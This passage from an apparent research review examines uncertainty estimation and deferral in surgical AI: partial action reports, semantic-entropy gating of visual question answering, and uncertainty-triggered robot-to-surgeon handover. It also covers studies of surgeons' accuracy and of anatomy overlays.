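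Coverage is easier to measure than risk because a hospital doesn't need to label anything. If a gate designed for 80% coverage suddenly showed 30% or 100% of its outputs, staff would know that something had changed. Normal coverage would be less informative, because the error rate could still be high.

### Whether a partial report helps a surgeon

Neither study tested its output with surgeons. During an operation, the report "hook, dissect" probably adds little, since the surgeon is holding the hook and knows what they are doing with it. The surgeon is more likely to be wrong about the target, but DELTA leaves the target blank in 79% of its reports. The partial reports may therefore not improve any decision, even if they are correct much more often than full triplets.

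A blank target is some evidence that the system has misidentified the tissue. When DELTA hid a target, the hidden label was wrong at least 35% of the time, whereas only 12% of the full triplets it showed contained any error. But treating every blank as a warning would put one in four out of five reports, which is far too many. The system would have to limit warnings to moments when the identity of the tissue matters, such as when the surgeon is about to place a clip.

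An instrument name alone could help a system that checks the critical view of safety, which has to detect when the surgeon is about to apply the first clip. A clipper entering the picture is a good sign of this, so the report can leave out the verb and target. The reports named the instrument correctly in 92% of admitted instances overall, but a developer would need the figure for clippers.

A display would also have to distinguish an instrument that is not acting on any tissue from one whose target the system cannot identify, because the two call for very different reactions from the surgeon. The label set includes "null target" for the first case. Xue and colleagues keep this label separate from a field that the system has left blank, but a surgeon glancing at a screen could easily confuse them.

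Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a similar confusion may be one reason hospital clinicians missed more treatments when the AI withheld some of its diagnoses. They contrast this with an earlier wildlife conservation study by Bondi and colleagues, in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Showing part of an output may therefore create a problem that withholding all of it avoids. The hospital clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI had deferred on part of them (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than when there was no AI (1.17).

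The comparison is imperfect because a diagnosis is a separate question, while a target is part of the same action as its instrument and verb. A surgeon who sees "hook, dissect" with no target knows there must be one. The clinicians had no such cue that a hidden diagnosis might be present.

Partial reports look more useful for searching recordings. A reviewer who wants to see every clip applied in an operation can search for "clipper, clip" and identify the tissue by eye. A search for clips on the cystic duct would miss any whose target was left blank. Statistics about targets would also be misleading, because the system omits tissues that are hard to recognise. A department that measured how long surgeons spent dissecting each structure would underestimate the time spent on those tissues.

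The evidence that the output itself can help is better for camera points. In *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different model to predict where the surgeon would act next. Their system cropped and enlarged the video around that point and showed it on a second monitor, next to the original view. They compared 12 gallbladder removals that used the extra view with 12 matched operations that did not.

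With the extra view, surgeons reported a lower workload and gave the camera assistant fewer spoken instructions. On average, they gave 2.9 fewer while dissecting Calot's triangle and 1.8 fewer while freeing the gallbladder from the liver. These surgeons could look back at the original picture whenever the enlarged view was wrong. They could not do that if a robotic arm moved the only camera, so such a system would need a stricter confidence threshold.

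Withholding a camera point need not do much harm, because the view can stay where it is. Switching repeatedly between withholding and reporting points is a harder problem. Gu and colleagues also showed 28 surgeons pairs of clips with the original and the automatically framed view. The surgeons preferred the automatic view for accuracy in 77% of comparisons, but for stability in only 49%. A gate that judges each frame separately, as in the camera-point study, could make the picture jump whenever a score crosses the threshold. A live version would have to combine scores over several seconds before moving the view, which would make it slower to follow the surgeon to a new area.

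## Answering questions about surgical images

A vision-language model takes an image and a typed or spoken question and answers in ordinary sentences instead of choosing from a short list of labels. If a surgeon asks which structure the hook is touching, the model may reply "The hook is touching the cystic duct" whether it recognised the duct or guessed.

The model assigns a probability to each word, but these probabilities mix uncertainty about the anatomy with uncertainty about the phrasing. Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested three families of models on questions about medical images and found all of them overconfident. The models remained overconfident at larger sizes and when prompted to reason step by step or state their confidence.

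### Ten answers to one question

Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answer rather than its wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question ten times, with settings that let the answers vary. A language model then compared the answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other. The simplest version of the score uses the same entropy formula as for phase models, but replaces each phase's probability with each group's share of the answers.

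Suppose the ten answers about the hook are all worded differently, but six mean the cystic duct, three the cystic artery and one the gallbladder. The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten meant the same thing and 2.30 if no two did. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 even if all ten named the cystic duct.

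Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on text questions using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on word probabilities.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, used discrete semantic entropy to filter GPT-4o's answers to 706 questions about radiology images. They asked each question 15 times and withheld the answer if the entropy exceeded 0.3. With the base-10 logarithms they used, the hook example would have an entropy of 0.39, so their filter would defer. Accuracy was 51.7% on all 706 questions and 76.3% on the 334 whose answers were not withheld. The filter withheld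 262 of the 341 wrong answers and 110 of the 365 correct ones.

Much of that gain came from declining to answer questions that asked for the abnormality. In the larger image set, GPT-4o named the abnormality correctly in only 14% of the images, and the gate passed just 11 of its 125 answers to that question. Accuracy on the set's other questions, about the type of scan, its plane and the organ, rose only from 74% to 81%. Each question took about six seconds and cost about $0.72. That delay is probably too long for a surgeon who is controlling a bleed, though one who has paused before clipping can wait.

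### QA-SNNE: adding the question to the score

A model's answers can agree with one another without addressing the question. In *When to Trust the Answer*, Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a surgical model that was asked where a pair of forceps was and instead described what the forceps were doing. They designed QA-SNNE to detect such answers.

It builds on an earlier measure, SNNE, which skips the grouping and compares every pair of answers:

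U = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)

Here n is the number of answers, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j, and τ is a constant. A more negative U means closer agreement. With 20 answers and τ = 1, U is about −3.9 if the answers are identical and −2.9 if they have nothing in common. QA-SNNE replaces sᵢⱼ with wᵢ · sᵢⱼ · wⱼ, where wᵢ is larger when answer i fits the question better, so agreement among answers that fit the question poorly counts for less.

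Carlini and colleagues tried three ways to judge how well an answer fits the question. The embedding variant turns the question and answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists. The entailment variant tests whether the two support or contradict each other. The cross-encoder variant feeds both into one network that scores the answer's relevance.

Carlini and colleagues tested five models on the 2,754 image-question pairs in the validation part of EndoVis18-VQA, a dataset of images and questions from robotic kidney surgery. PitVQA and SurgicalGPT had been trained on these questions, but Llama 3.2, MedGemma and Qwen2.5 had not. The pairs use only 35 different questions, and the researchers reworded each question once without changing the images or the correct answers. For example, "Where is clip applier located?" became "Where is the clip applier currently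 positioned within the surgical field?"

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. For each model, it follows the QA-SNNE variant that did best on the original questions.

| Model | Best variant | SNNE, original | QA-SNNE, original | SNNE, reworded | QA-SNNE, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Cross-encoder | 0.510 | 0.789 | 0.638 | 0.528 |
| MedGemma | Embedding | 0.721 | 0.690 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
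| Qwen2.5 | Cross-encoder | 0.536 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| PitVQA | Embedding | 0.886 | 0.914 | 0.588 | 0.760 |
| SurgicalGPT | Embedding | 0.893 | 0.993 | 0.795 | 0.502 |

On the original questions, QA-SNNE's best variant beat all three earlier measures for four of the five models. But for three models, a developer who chose the variant that did best on those questions would have ended up with one that did little better than guessing when the questions were reworded. The embedding variant was the most consistent of the three variants. Averaged over the five models, it scored 0.73 on the original questions, compared with 0.71 for SNNE, and both scored 0.67 on the reworded ones. On a separate set of 4,766 questions about pituitary surgery, the embedding variant averaged 0.80 and SNNE averaged 0.77. Adding the question to the score therefore helped some models a lot but made little difference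 on average.

### Why 98% accuracy can mean little

Carlini and colleagues used −3.5 as the gate's threshold throughout. On the reworded questions, this threshold with the entailment variant correctly sorted 93% to 98% of the answers from the three models without surgical training. They recommend that variant for deciding when to abstain.

The 98% figure is for MedGemma, where the same variant had an AUROC of 0.511. A score that ranks answers barely better than chance can sort 98% of them correctly only if about 95% or more share the same label, correct or incorrect. MedGemma's answers rarely resembled the reference answers, so nearly all of them presumably counted as incorrect, and a gate that rejected everything would have done about as well. By contrast, on the original questions, the entailment variant ranked PitVQA's answers well (AUROC 0.879) but sorted only 1% of them correctly, evidently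 because it rejected almost everything from a model that was usually right.

Another problem is that an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, was high enough. One reference answer is "large needle driver is located at right top", so an answer that put the instrument at "left bottom" would match six of the eight words and pass as correct. Carlini and colleagues also count "Yes, the large needle driver is being used" as correct in a case where the instrument was looping a thread. The AUROC figures therefore partly measure how well the confidence score detects unusual phrasing, but a surgeon needs it to detect wrong facts.

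### Separate scores for objects, relations and the scene

Song and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the image instead of from repeated answers. Their system builds a scene graph, a map of the instruments and tissues in view and their relations, such as "grasper touching liver". Three networks then estimate uncertainty about the objects, their relations and the scene as a whole. The system answers only if all three estimates are below their thresholds. Otherwise it reports the largest source of uncertainty, such as ambiguous contact between tool and tissue, which could help the surgeon decide what to check.

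The system answered 63.58% of the test questions correctly. Despite the study's title, the system's calibration layer did not reduce expected calibration error, the usual measure, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 16.88% without the layer and 16.97% with it, compared with 16.76% for MCAN, an ordinary question-answering model with no scene graph. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the system's Brier score, which was slightly better than MCAN's (0.341 compared with 0.350).

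The ranking was much better than the calibration. Song and colleagues report selective answering mostly as a curve, which shows almost no errors when the system answered only the 30% of questions it was most confident about. Its error rate was 36.4% when it answered them all. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, averaged 8.6% across all levels of coverage. A perfect ranking of the same answers would lower that by only one percentage point, to 7.6%.

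That result may not carry over to new operations. All 292,363 questions come from 16 video clips, and Song and colleagues split the data into exactly 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. This suggests that they divided the questions rather than the clips. If so, the system had already trained on the operations in its test set. They leave tests on unseen clips to future work.

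The three estimates also depend on confidence scores from elsewhere in the system. Song and colleagues had no surgeons' ratings of uncertainty to train on, so they used substitute targets. They trained the scene estimate to match 1 minus the probability of the model's top answer. When the model is confidently wrong, training therefore pushes the scene estimate towards low uncertainty.

The explanations need more testing too. In the published example of a deferral, the system reports doubt about the relation between tool and tissue. By its rule, it should have named the scene instead, because the scene estimate is higher (0.648 compared with 0.612). All three estimates in the example are identical to the averages for wrong answers, so it may not show a real case.

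Song and colleagues warn that low uncertainty could create a "false sense of reassurance" and lead surgeons to rely on the system uncritically. Surgeons might also take the system's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, but the risk of uncritical reliance arises when the system answers, so better explanations for deferred questions would not reduce it.

### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose the hook is touching the common bile duct, and all ten answers name the cystic duct. The semantic entropy is 0, the same as if all ten were right. Because 0 is the lowest possible value, any threshold that withholds this answer withholds every answer. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects arbitrary errors and does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

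Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem in text-only models. They call an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all mean the same as the wrong one. For one model answering science questions, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. This kind of gate may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

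Reasoning before answering may add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons.

When Wienholt and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name the abnormality in radiology images, 31 of its 125 answers were consistent enough to pass the gate. Only 3 of those 31 (9.7%) were correct, compared with 12.8% of all 125 answers.

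One likely cause is that a model answers from the question and makes little use of the image. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SurgCheck* on frames from gallbladder removals. A question such as "What action is the bipolar performing?" hints at the answer, because surgeons mostly use bipolar forceps to coagulate. When they removed the image, one model's score on questions about actions fell only from 79.4 to 72.6. When they kept the image but removed the instrument's name from the question, the score fell to 29.7.

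Repeating the question cannot expose such an answer, because the clue is there every time. Carlini and colleagues' published example rewordings also keep the instrument's name, so asking again without it might work better.

Another approach is to change the image. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models yes-or-no questions about medical images. When they swapped each image for an unrelated one, accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, but average confidence rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. They then built a score from how much the support for an answer changes when the image is missing, black, noisy or blurred. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. With errors limited to 10% of the answers it passes, a gate could pass 50% of all answers using the new score and 14% using semantic entropy. The score must be trained on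 labelled mistakes, and so far it works only for yes-or-no questions.

A second model can also help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors that a smaller model from another family made. Two surgical models trained on the same few public recordings would probably share more of their errors.

Neither surgical study counted consistent wrong answers. Carlini and colleagues discuss answers that agree with each other but miss the question, but they do not report how often a model repeated a wrong answer that addressed it. They already have 20 answers to every question, so they could count these cases without new recordings if someone graded the answers by meaning. Song and colleagues did not compare repeated answers. Their curve suggests that very confident errors were rare, but it covers only the 16 clips.

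No surgeon used either system. Clinical experts had helped prepare the questions and check the scene graphs for the data that Song and colleagues used, but they did not rate the system's uncertainty. The study by Carlini and colleagues had no human participants.

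## Returning control to the surgeon in robotic suturing

When a suturing robot defers, the surgeon must take over the instrument, possibly in the middle of a stitch, because someone has to hold the needle. A system that only labels video can defer by withholding a label. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that hands over control when several trained models disagree about the next movement. The paper reports tests only in a simulator, and no surgeon took over during them.

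### Levels of surgical autonomy

In most robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controls, and robotic arms copy the movements inside the patient. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, describe five levels of autonomy:

- Level 0: the robot only copies the surgeon's movements.
- Level 1: the robot guides or restricts the surgeon's movements but never takes control.
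- Level 2: the robot carries out one task, such as a row of stitches, to the surgeon's specifications.
- Level 3: the robot plans the task itself, the surgeon approves the plan, and the robot adjusts it while working.
- Level 4: the robot plans and carries out a series of tasks.

Most commercial systems are still at Level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026). Research robots have reached higher levels. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes one that joined sections of bowel in four pigs and stitched more consistently than expert surgeons. Empleo and colleagues place their system at Levels 2 to 3, where the robot has control for the length of a task.

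### Four policies and one needle

A policy is a program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. It controls the instrument, whereas the conformal forecasts described earlier only predict its path. Empleo and colleagues used diffusion policies, which produce each planned movement through 100 steps of the same kind of noise removal that ACT-Net uses. Each plan covers the gripper's position, angle and opening over eight time steps. The robot carries out four of those time steps before the policies plan again from new images.

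The researchers trained four policies separately on the same set of about 100 needle insertions in the simulator, so each ended up with different internal settings. A program performed these "expert demonstrations" using the exact positions of the needle and the entry point, which the policies did not receive. The policies should produce similar movements in familiar scenes, but their training does not ensure this in unfamiliar ones.

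The robot follows the average of the four plans, and the spread around that average measures the uncertainty, as with groups of recognition models. If the plans move the gripper 6, 9, 12 and 15 millimetres to the right, the robot moves it 10.5 millimetres, the same as for plans of 10, 10, 11 and 11 millimetres, but the variance is 45 times as large. Empleo and colleagues calculate how all parts of the movement vary, separately and together, and use the largest value.

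Policies can also disagree when all of them are right. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, two policies may go left and two right. Empleo and colleagues recognise that such cases make it hard to establish a normal level of disagreement. Averaging a left turn and a right turn can also lead straight into the obstacle.

To detect unfamiliar scenes, the researchers first run the system in familiar ones and fit a normal distribution to the disagreement they measure. During suturing, a likelihood ratio test compares how well the latest disagreement value fits this distribution and an alternative. If it fits the familiar distribution too poorly, the system is meant to return control to the surgeon before the robot's next movement.

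The test uses a 5% significance level, which is lenient for a check that repeats throughout a stitch. If each check in a familiar scene had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks were independent, 20 checks would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Consecutive checks tend to give similar results, so the real figure would probably be lower.

### Fifty-six runs without a takeover

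Empleo and colleagues changed the simulated scene in four ways. The surgical target was a suture pad, an artificial block for practising stitches.

| Change | Runs | What the detector did |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 12 | Raised an alarm at step 30, after a drop at step 8 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Raised alarms throughout |
| Pad moved during the approach | 9 | Raised alarms for some movements |
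| Pad moved after the needle entered it | 27 | Raised an alarm at about step 70 |

Disagreement rose when the scene was unlike the training data, but the results do not show how reliably disagreement separated familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. The published graphs combine all the runs of each test and apply the detector to the highest uncertainty at each step, so a single run out of 12 can trigger the alarm for the whole group. If each run had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, 12 independent runs in a familiar scene would trigger the alarm at about 46% of steps.

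The researchers displayed the alarms but let the policies continue so they could observe the robot's behaviour. They report no success rates with or without the safety measures, and no detection rate for individual runs. A journal version, *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning Framework for Robotic Suturing* (2026), describes the same kinds of test in a simulator.

An image-based detector can be late, as it was when the needle dropped. The pad or the gripper hid most of the needle, so the images changed little when it fell, and the robot continued for 22 steps without a needle before the alarm.

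When the pad moved, the policies often followed it to its new position and kept trying to complete the insertion, even when disagreement was high. An unfamiliar scene therefore does not always lead to failure, and some handovers would interrupt a stitch that the robot could have finished. Calculating selective risk would require knowing which runs succeeded.

Empleo and colleagues also suggest that the camera result shows promise for automating the critical view of safety. That is a large step from that result, because a detector can identify an unusual camera angle without being able to determine whether the surgeon has exposed the right anatomy.

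### A limit on movement

The system has a second safeguard for cases that the detector misses. It draws an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the stitch and keeps the instrument inside it, so that the robot cannot pull the needle violently out of the wound. The calculation uses

h = 1 − (x²/a² + y²/b² + z²/c²)

where x, y and z are the distances from the centre, and a, b and c are the distances from the centre to the edge along each axis. The value of h is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. The controller limits the outward speed to a constant times h. With a constant of 10 millimetres per second and an edge 10 millimetres away, an instrument 5 millimetres from the centre can move outwards at up to 7.5 millimetres per second. At 8 millimetres the limit is 3.6, and at the edge it is zero.

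This limit could stay on while the surgeon is in control, which might help during a rushed takeover. But Empleo and colleagues could apply it only to a recorded movement, because the simulator's control loop could run at most once per second. The limit also does not stop the robot from damaging tissue inside the ellipsoid.

### A real takeover on animal tissue

A person did take over in an earlier study of a simpler task, *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025). A research version of the da Vinci surgical robot pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five networks, trained only in simulation, proposed each movement. When the researchers also tried Monte Carlo dropout, the robot failed in all ten familiar trials.

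The amount of disagreement did little to distinguish successful trials from failures. Its change over the first step distinguished them much better, because disagreement tended to fall more sharply in trials that later succeeded. The researchers therefore had a person finish the task using the surgeon's controls if disagreement about position fell by less than a set threshold.

Without handovers, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials. With the position threshold, it handed over 23 trials, 19 of which would otherwise have failed. It attempted the other 17 alone and failed in two. In the terms used for video, coverage was 43% and selective risk fell from 53% to 12%. Thompson and colleagues put the failure rate of the robot and person together at 5%.

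This is good evidence that disagreement can support a handover, but the conditions were favourable. The alarm came at the start of the task, and the test used a piece of meat on a bench, so there was no bleeding while someone worked out what to do. The threshold also transferred poorly to a task with two robotic arms, where it triggered seven handovers in ten trials although only one was necessary.

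### Failures on which the policies agree

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, tested disagreement on a wider range of failures. They adapted the method of Thompson and colleagues to three policies and four tasks. Two of the tasks were in simulation and two were on a real robot with artificial tissue. Disagreement caught only 32% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful ones.

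Their own detector caught 96% with the same false alarm rate. It learns from successful demonstrations how the view from a camera near the instrument's tip normally changes after a given movement, and it raises an alarm when the actual view is too unusual. The researchers used conformal calibration to set each task's threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs.

The table shows the results for picking up a needle in simulation:

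| Failure | Caught by disagreement | Caught by the new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Insecure grasp | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Robot moved differently from its commands | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Unfamiliar starting position | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Needle slipped | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Blood on the image | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The result for unfamiliar starting positions raises the most concern about the suturing proposal, which relies on disagreement to reveal unfamiliar scenes. The comparison is indirect because Huang and colleagues used a different kind of policy and measured changes in disagreement, not its level. Still, policies trained on the same demonstrations can all propose the same wrong movement.

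The new detector's performance depends heavily on the camera. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, it caught only 46% of failures. In keyhole surgery the view comes from an endoscope, so a hospital could not assume the detector would reach the higher figure.

### When to hand over

Most earlier systems switch control between the robot and the surgeon according to the step of the task. For example, the robot might insert the needle and the surgeon tie the knot. Empleo and colleagues argue that the switch should also depend on the robot's uncertainty, because a routine step can become risky when the scene changes. They add that the surgeon's corrections could serve as new training examples.

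The argument is sound, but uncertainty can trigger a handover at any moment, not only at the natural pause between steps. Suppose a handover does 1% as much harm as an error before the needle enters the tissue, and 20% as much when the needle is halfway through. Under Chow's rule, the robot should then hand over when its confidence is below 0.99 before entry, but only when it is below 0.80 halfway through. The robot should therefore hand over less readily during a stitch than between stitches, unless an error during the stitch would also do much more harm. Disagreement is not a probability, so a developer would have to measure how often the robot fails at each level of disagreement before using such thresholds.

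### How long a takeover takes

No one appears to have published measurements of how long surgeons need to take over from an autonomous robot. Nagy and Haidegger (2022) noted in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* that studies of surgical automation rarely test handovers.

The nearest measurement comes from a driving experiment. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, fitted a da Vinci console with a steering wheel and connected it to a car simulator. Fifteen drivers typed on a phone, with their heads outside the console, until an alarm signaled them to take over. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the alarm came three seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to touch the controls in runs without a collision and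 2.8 seconds in runs with one.

Speed therefore did little to distinguish good takeovers from bad ones, and understanding the situation seemed to matter more. In the last two of the four scenarios, drivers who correctly answered more questions about their surroundings had fewer collisions. A surgeon watching the robot would probably react faster than someone typing on a phone, but might need longer to work out where the needle is and what it has passed through.

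Other driving studies suggest that the design of the handover matters. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) reports that handing back control in two phases, with guidance through the steering wheel, cut the average takeover time from about 8.0 to 4.4 seconds. Stanford Bio-X describes drivers who steered too much or too little after regaining control under changed conditions. A surgeon who takes over a needle under tension could similarly pull too hard or too gently at first.

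An alert can prevent harm only if detecting the problem and taking over together take less time than the harm takes to occur. Huang and colleagues' detector took about one second on average. Adding the drivers' takeover time of 2.7 seconds gives 3.7 seconds, which would be too long if a slipping needle tore the tissue after three. Surgeons interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* said they must respond to bleeding within seconds.

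The robot can gain time by making the situation safe before the surgeon takes over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) describes how cars do this by slowing down. Stopping is less reliable in surgery, because breathing and heartbeat can move the tissue against a needle that the robot holds still. Letting go could lose the needle, and backing out could tear the wound. The right response depends on the stage of the stitch, so developers would have to define a safe position for each stage. Empleo and colleagues specify when their robot should release control, but not how it should hold the needle until the surgeon is ready.

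A late alert can be worse than none, because it may interrupt a robot that was about to correct itself or distract a surgeon who has already noticed the problem. If the robot releases control at once, nobody is guiding the needle until the surgeon responds. Nagy and Haidegger warn that surgeons may lose track of the operation while a robot works, and lose skill if they rarely have to step in. Surgeons who expect an alert may also watch less closely.

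Researchers could test much of this in the existing simulator. They could drop the needle while surgeons supervised the robot, varying the delay before the alarm and leaving the alarm out of some runs. Recording when each surgeon regained control, and how far the needle had moved by then, would show how late an alarm can come and still help.

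## How surgeons use AI displays, in experiments and in live operations

When the system defers, the result depends on how well the surgeon judges the case and on how the display has influenced what they believe. Researchers have studied both, mostly with recordings. Surgeons have also started using AI displays in live operations, including one used in London that can show a confidence score beside its outline of the anatomy.

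### Surgeons' accuracy and confidence

*Surgeons vs. Computer Vision* (Mezzina, De Backer and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 people with an AI model at recognising the phases of robot-assisted partial nephrectomy, in which the surgeon removes a kidney tumour and leaves the rest of the organ. The operation has 15 phases, which often occur out of order. The participants were medical students, 34 surgical trainees, and consultants (senior specialists). Each participant saw 17 still images from one operation and then 17 ten-second clips, chose a phase for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

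| Group | Accuracy on still images | Accuracy on ten-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 30.3% | 43.6% |
| Surgical trainees | 41.5% | 52.9% |
| Consultants | 41.2% | 53.2% |
| Models with similar input | 54.9% | 58.8% |

Consultants were the most confident group, but they were no more accurate than trainees. Confidence did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any group. Consultants who thought ten-second clips were long enough were more confident than those who wanted longer clips, but not significantly more accurate.

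The lack of a significant correlation between confidence and accuracy is weaker evidence than the comparison between consultants and trainees. With 34 trainees, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. The correlation also seems to be between participants, measuring whether more confident people got more answers right. But a surgeon deciding whether to trust their own judgment needs to know whether they are right more often on the images they feel sure about. Mezzina and colleagues could calculate this without a new experiment, because they collected a confidence rating for every answer.

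The comparison with the models is not entirely fair. Each participant answered 17 questions, with at least one from every phase. Clamping the kidney's blood vessels takes about two minutes of a two-hour operation, but it made up at least 6% of the test. The models' accuracy apparently counts every second of video equally, so the short phases that people found hard affect it much less.

If a gate defers a doubtful clip to a consultant who sees only the same ten seconds, the consultant would be right about half the time. Deferring then helps only if the model is right less often than the consultant on those clips. A reviewer who can replay the preceding minutes should do better. Consultants' accuracy rose by 12 percentage points when they saw ten seconds of video instead of a still image, and 79 of the 100 participants wanted longer clips. The operating surgeon has seen the whole operation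 so far and rarely needs to be told the phase.

### Noticing injuries with an anatomy overlay

EUREKA, a commercial system from the Japanese company Anaut, colours selected structures in surgical video. In *AI-Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether the colouring helps surgeons notice real injuries. They randomly assigned 75 surgeons to watch five clips with the colouring and 75 to watch the same clips without it.

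Three of the clips contained an injury. In Video A, the surgeon burned the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder, during a fairly routine bowel operation. Nobody noticed until two days later. Video C showed a ureter injury during a difficult rectal cancer operation. The surgeon discovered the injury before the operation ended. Video D showed an injury to the pancreas that was found only after surgery. The other two clips showed similar dissections without an injury.

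Participants knew that only some clips contained an injury. They watched each two- to three-minute clip once, clicked when they thought an injury had occurred, and named the organ. They could also report an injury at the end of the clip.

| Injury | Recognised with overlay | Recognised without overlay | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Recognised as it happened, with and without overlay |
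|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A, ureter | 40.0% | 22.7% | 17.3 (2.9 to 31.8) | 20.0% and 5.3% |
| Video C, ureter | 50.7% | 28.0% | 22.7 (7.4 to 37.9) | 18.7% and 4.0% |
| Video D, pancreas | 77.3% | 70.7% | 6.7 (−7.4 to 20.8) | 32.0% and 32.0% |

The overlay helped surgeons notice both ureter injuries, but about half or more of those who had it still missed them. Few surgeons in either group recognised an injury during the 10 to 18 seconds while it was happening. Many who answered later may have been responding to later signs, such as urine leaking from the burned ureter in Video A. Noticing those signs can still lead to an earlier repair, but it is too late to prevent the injury.

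The 6.7-point difference for Video D is not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a moderate harm to a large benefit, so the study does not show that the overlay is useless for the pancreas.

The overlay did not noticeably increase false alarms. In each of the two clips without an injury, 9 of the 75 surgeons with the overlay reported one, compared with 7 and 15 of those without it. But injuries are far rarer in practice than in the test. Ryu and colleagues cite rates of 0.28% to 1.5% for ureter injuries in colorectal surgery. If 10 of 1,000 operations involved one, and surgeons with the overlay judged each operation as they judged the clips, they would notice four or five injuries and wrongly suspect an injury in about 119 of the other operations. A wrong suspicion usually leads only to a second look, and surgeons who have not been told to search for injuries would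 probably suspect fewer.

### Experienced surgeons and the overlay

Ryu and colleagues also divided the participants by whether they held a Japanese certificate of technical skill in keyhole surgery. The table shows the share of each group that recognised the injury.

| Injury | Certified, with overlay | Certified, without | Not certified, with overlay | Not certified, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
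| Video A, ureter | 22.2% | 15.4% | 50.0% | 26.5% |
| Video C, ureter | 44.4% | 34.6% | 54.2% | 24.5% |
| Video D, pancreas | 70.4% | 84.6% | 81.3% | 63.3% |

Certified surgeons recognised the pancreas injury less often with the overlay (70.4%) than without it (84.6%). The difference was not significant, and the groups contained only 27 and 26 surgeons. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 36 points worse with the overlay to 8 points better. Ryu and colleagues suggest that colouring might distract experienced surgeons or disrupt their usual way of searching an image, but they call this speculative.

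The overlay's effect differed significantly between certified and uncertified surgeons in Video D (p = 0.035), but this was one of three such tests, and Ryu and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests. The usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.017. The result justifies a larger test with experienced surgeons, but it is too weak to justify taking the overlay away from them yet.

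The figures for surgeons without the overlay matter more for deciding when a system should defer. Only 4 of these 26 certified surgeons noticed the burned ureter, a smaller share than among their uncertified colleagues. The numbers are small, and watching an unfamiliar clip is in some ways harder than operating. Still, a system that deferred on Video A would have handed the case to people who mostly missed the injury too, whether or not they were certified.

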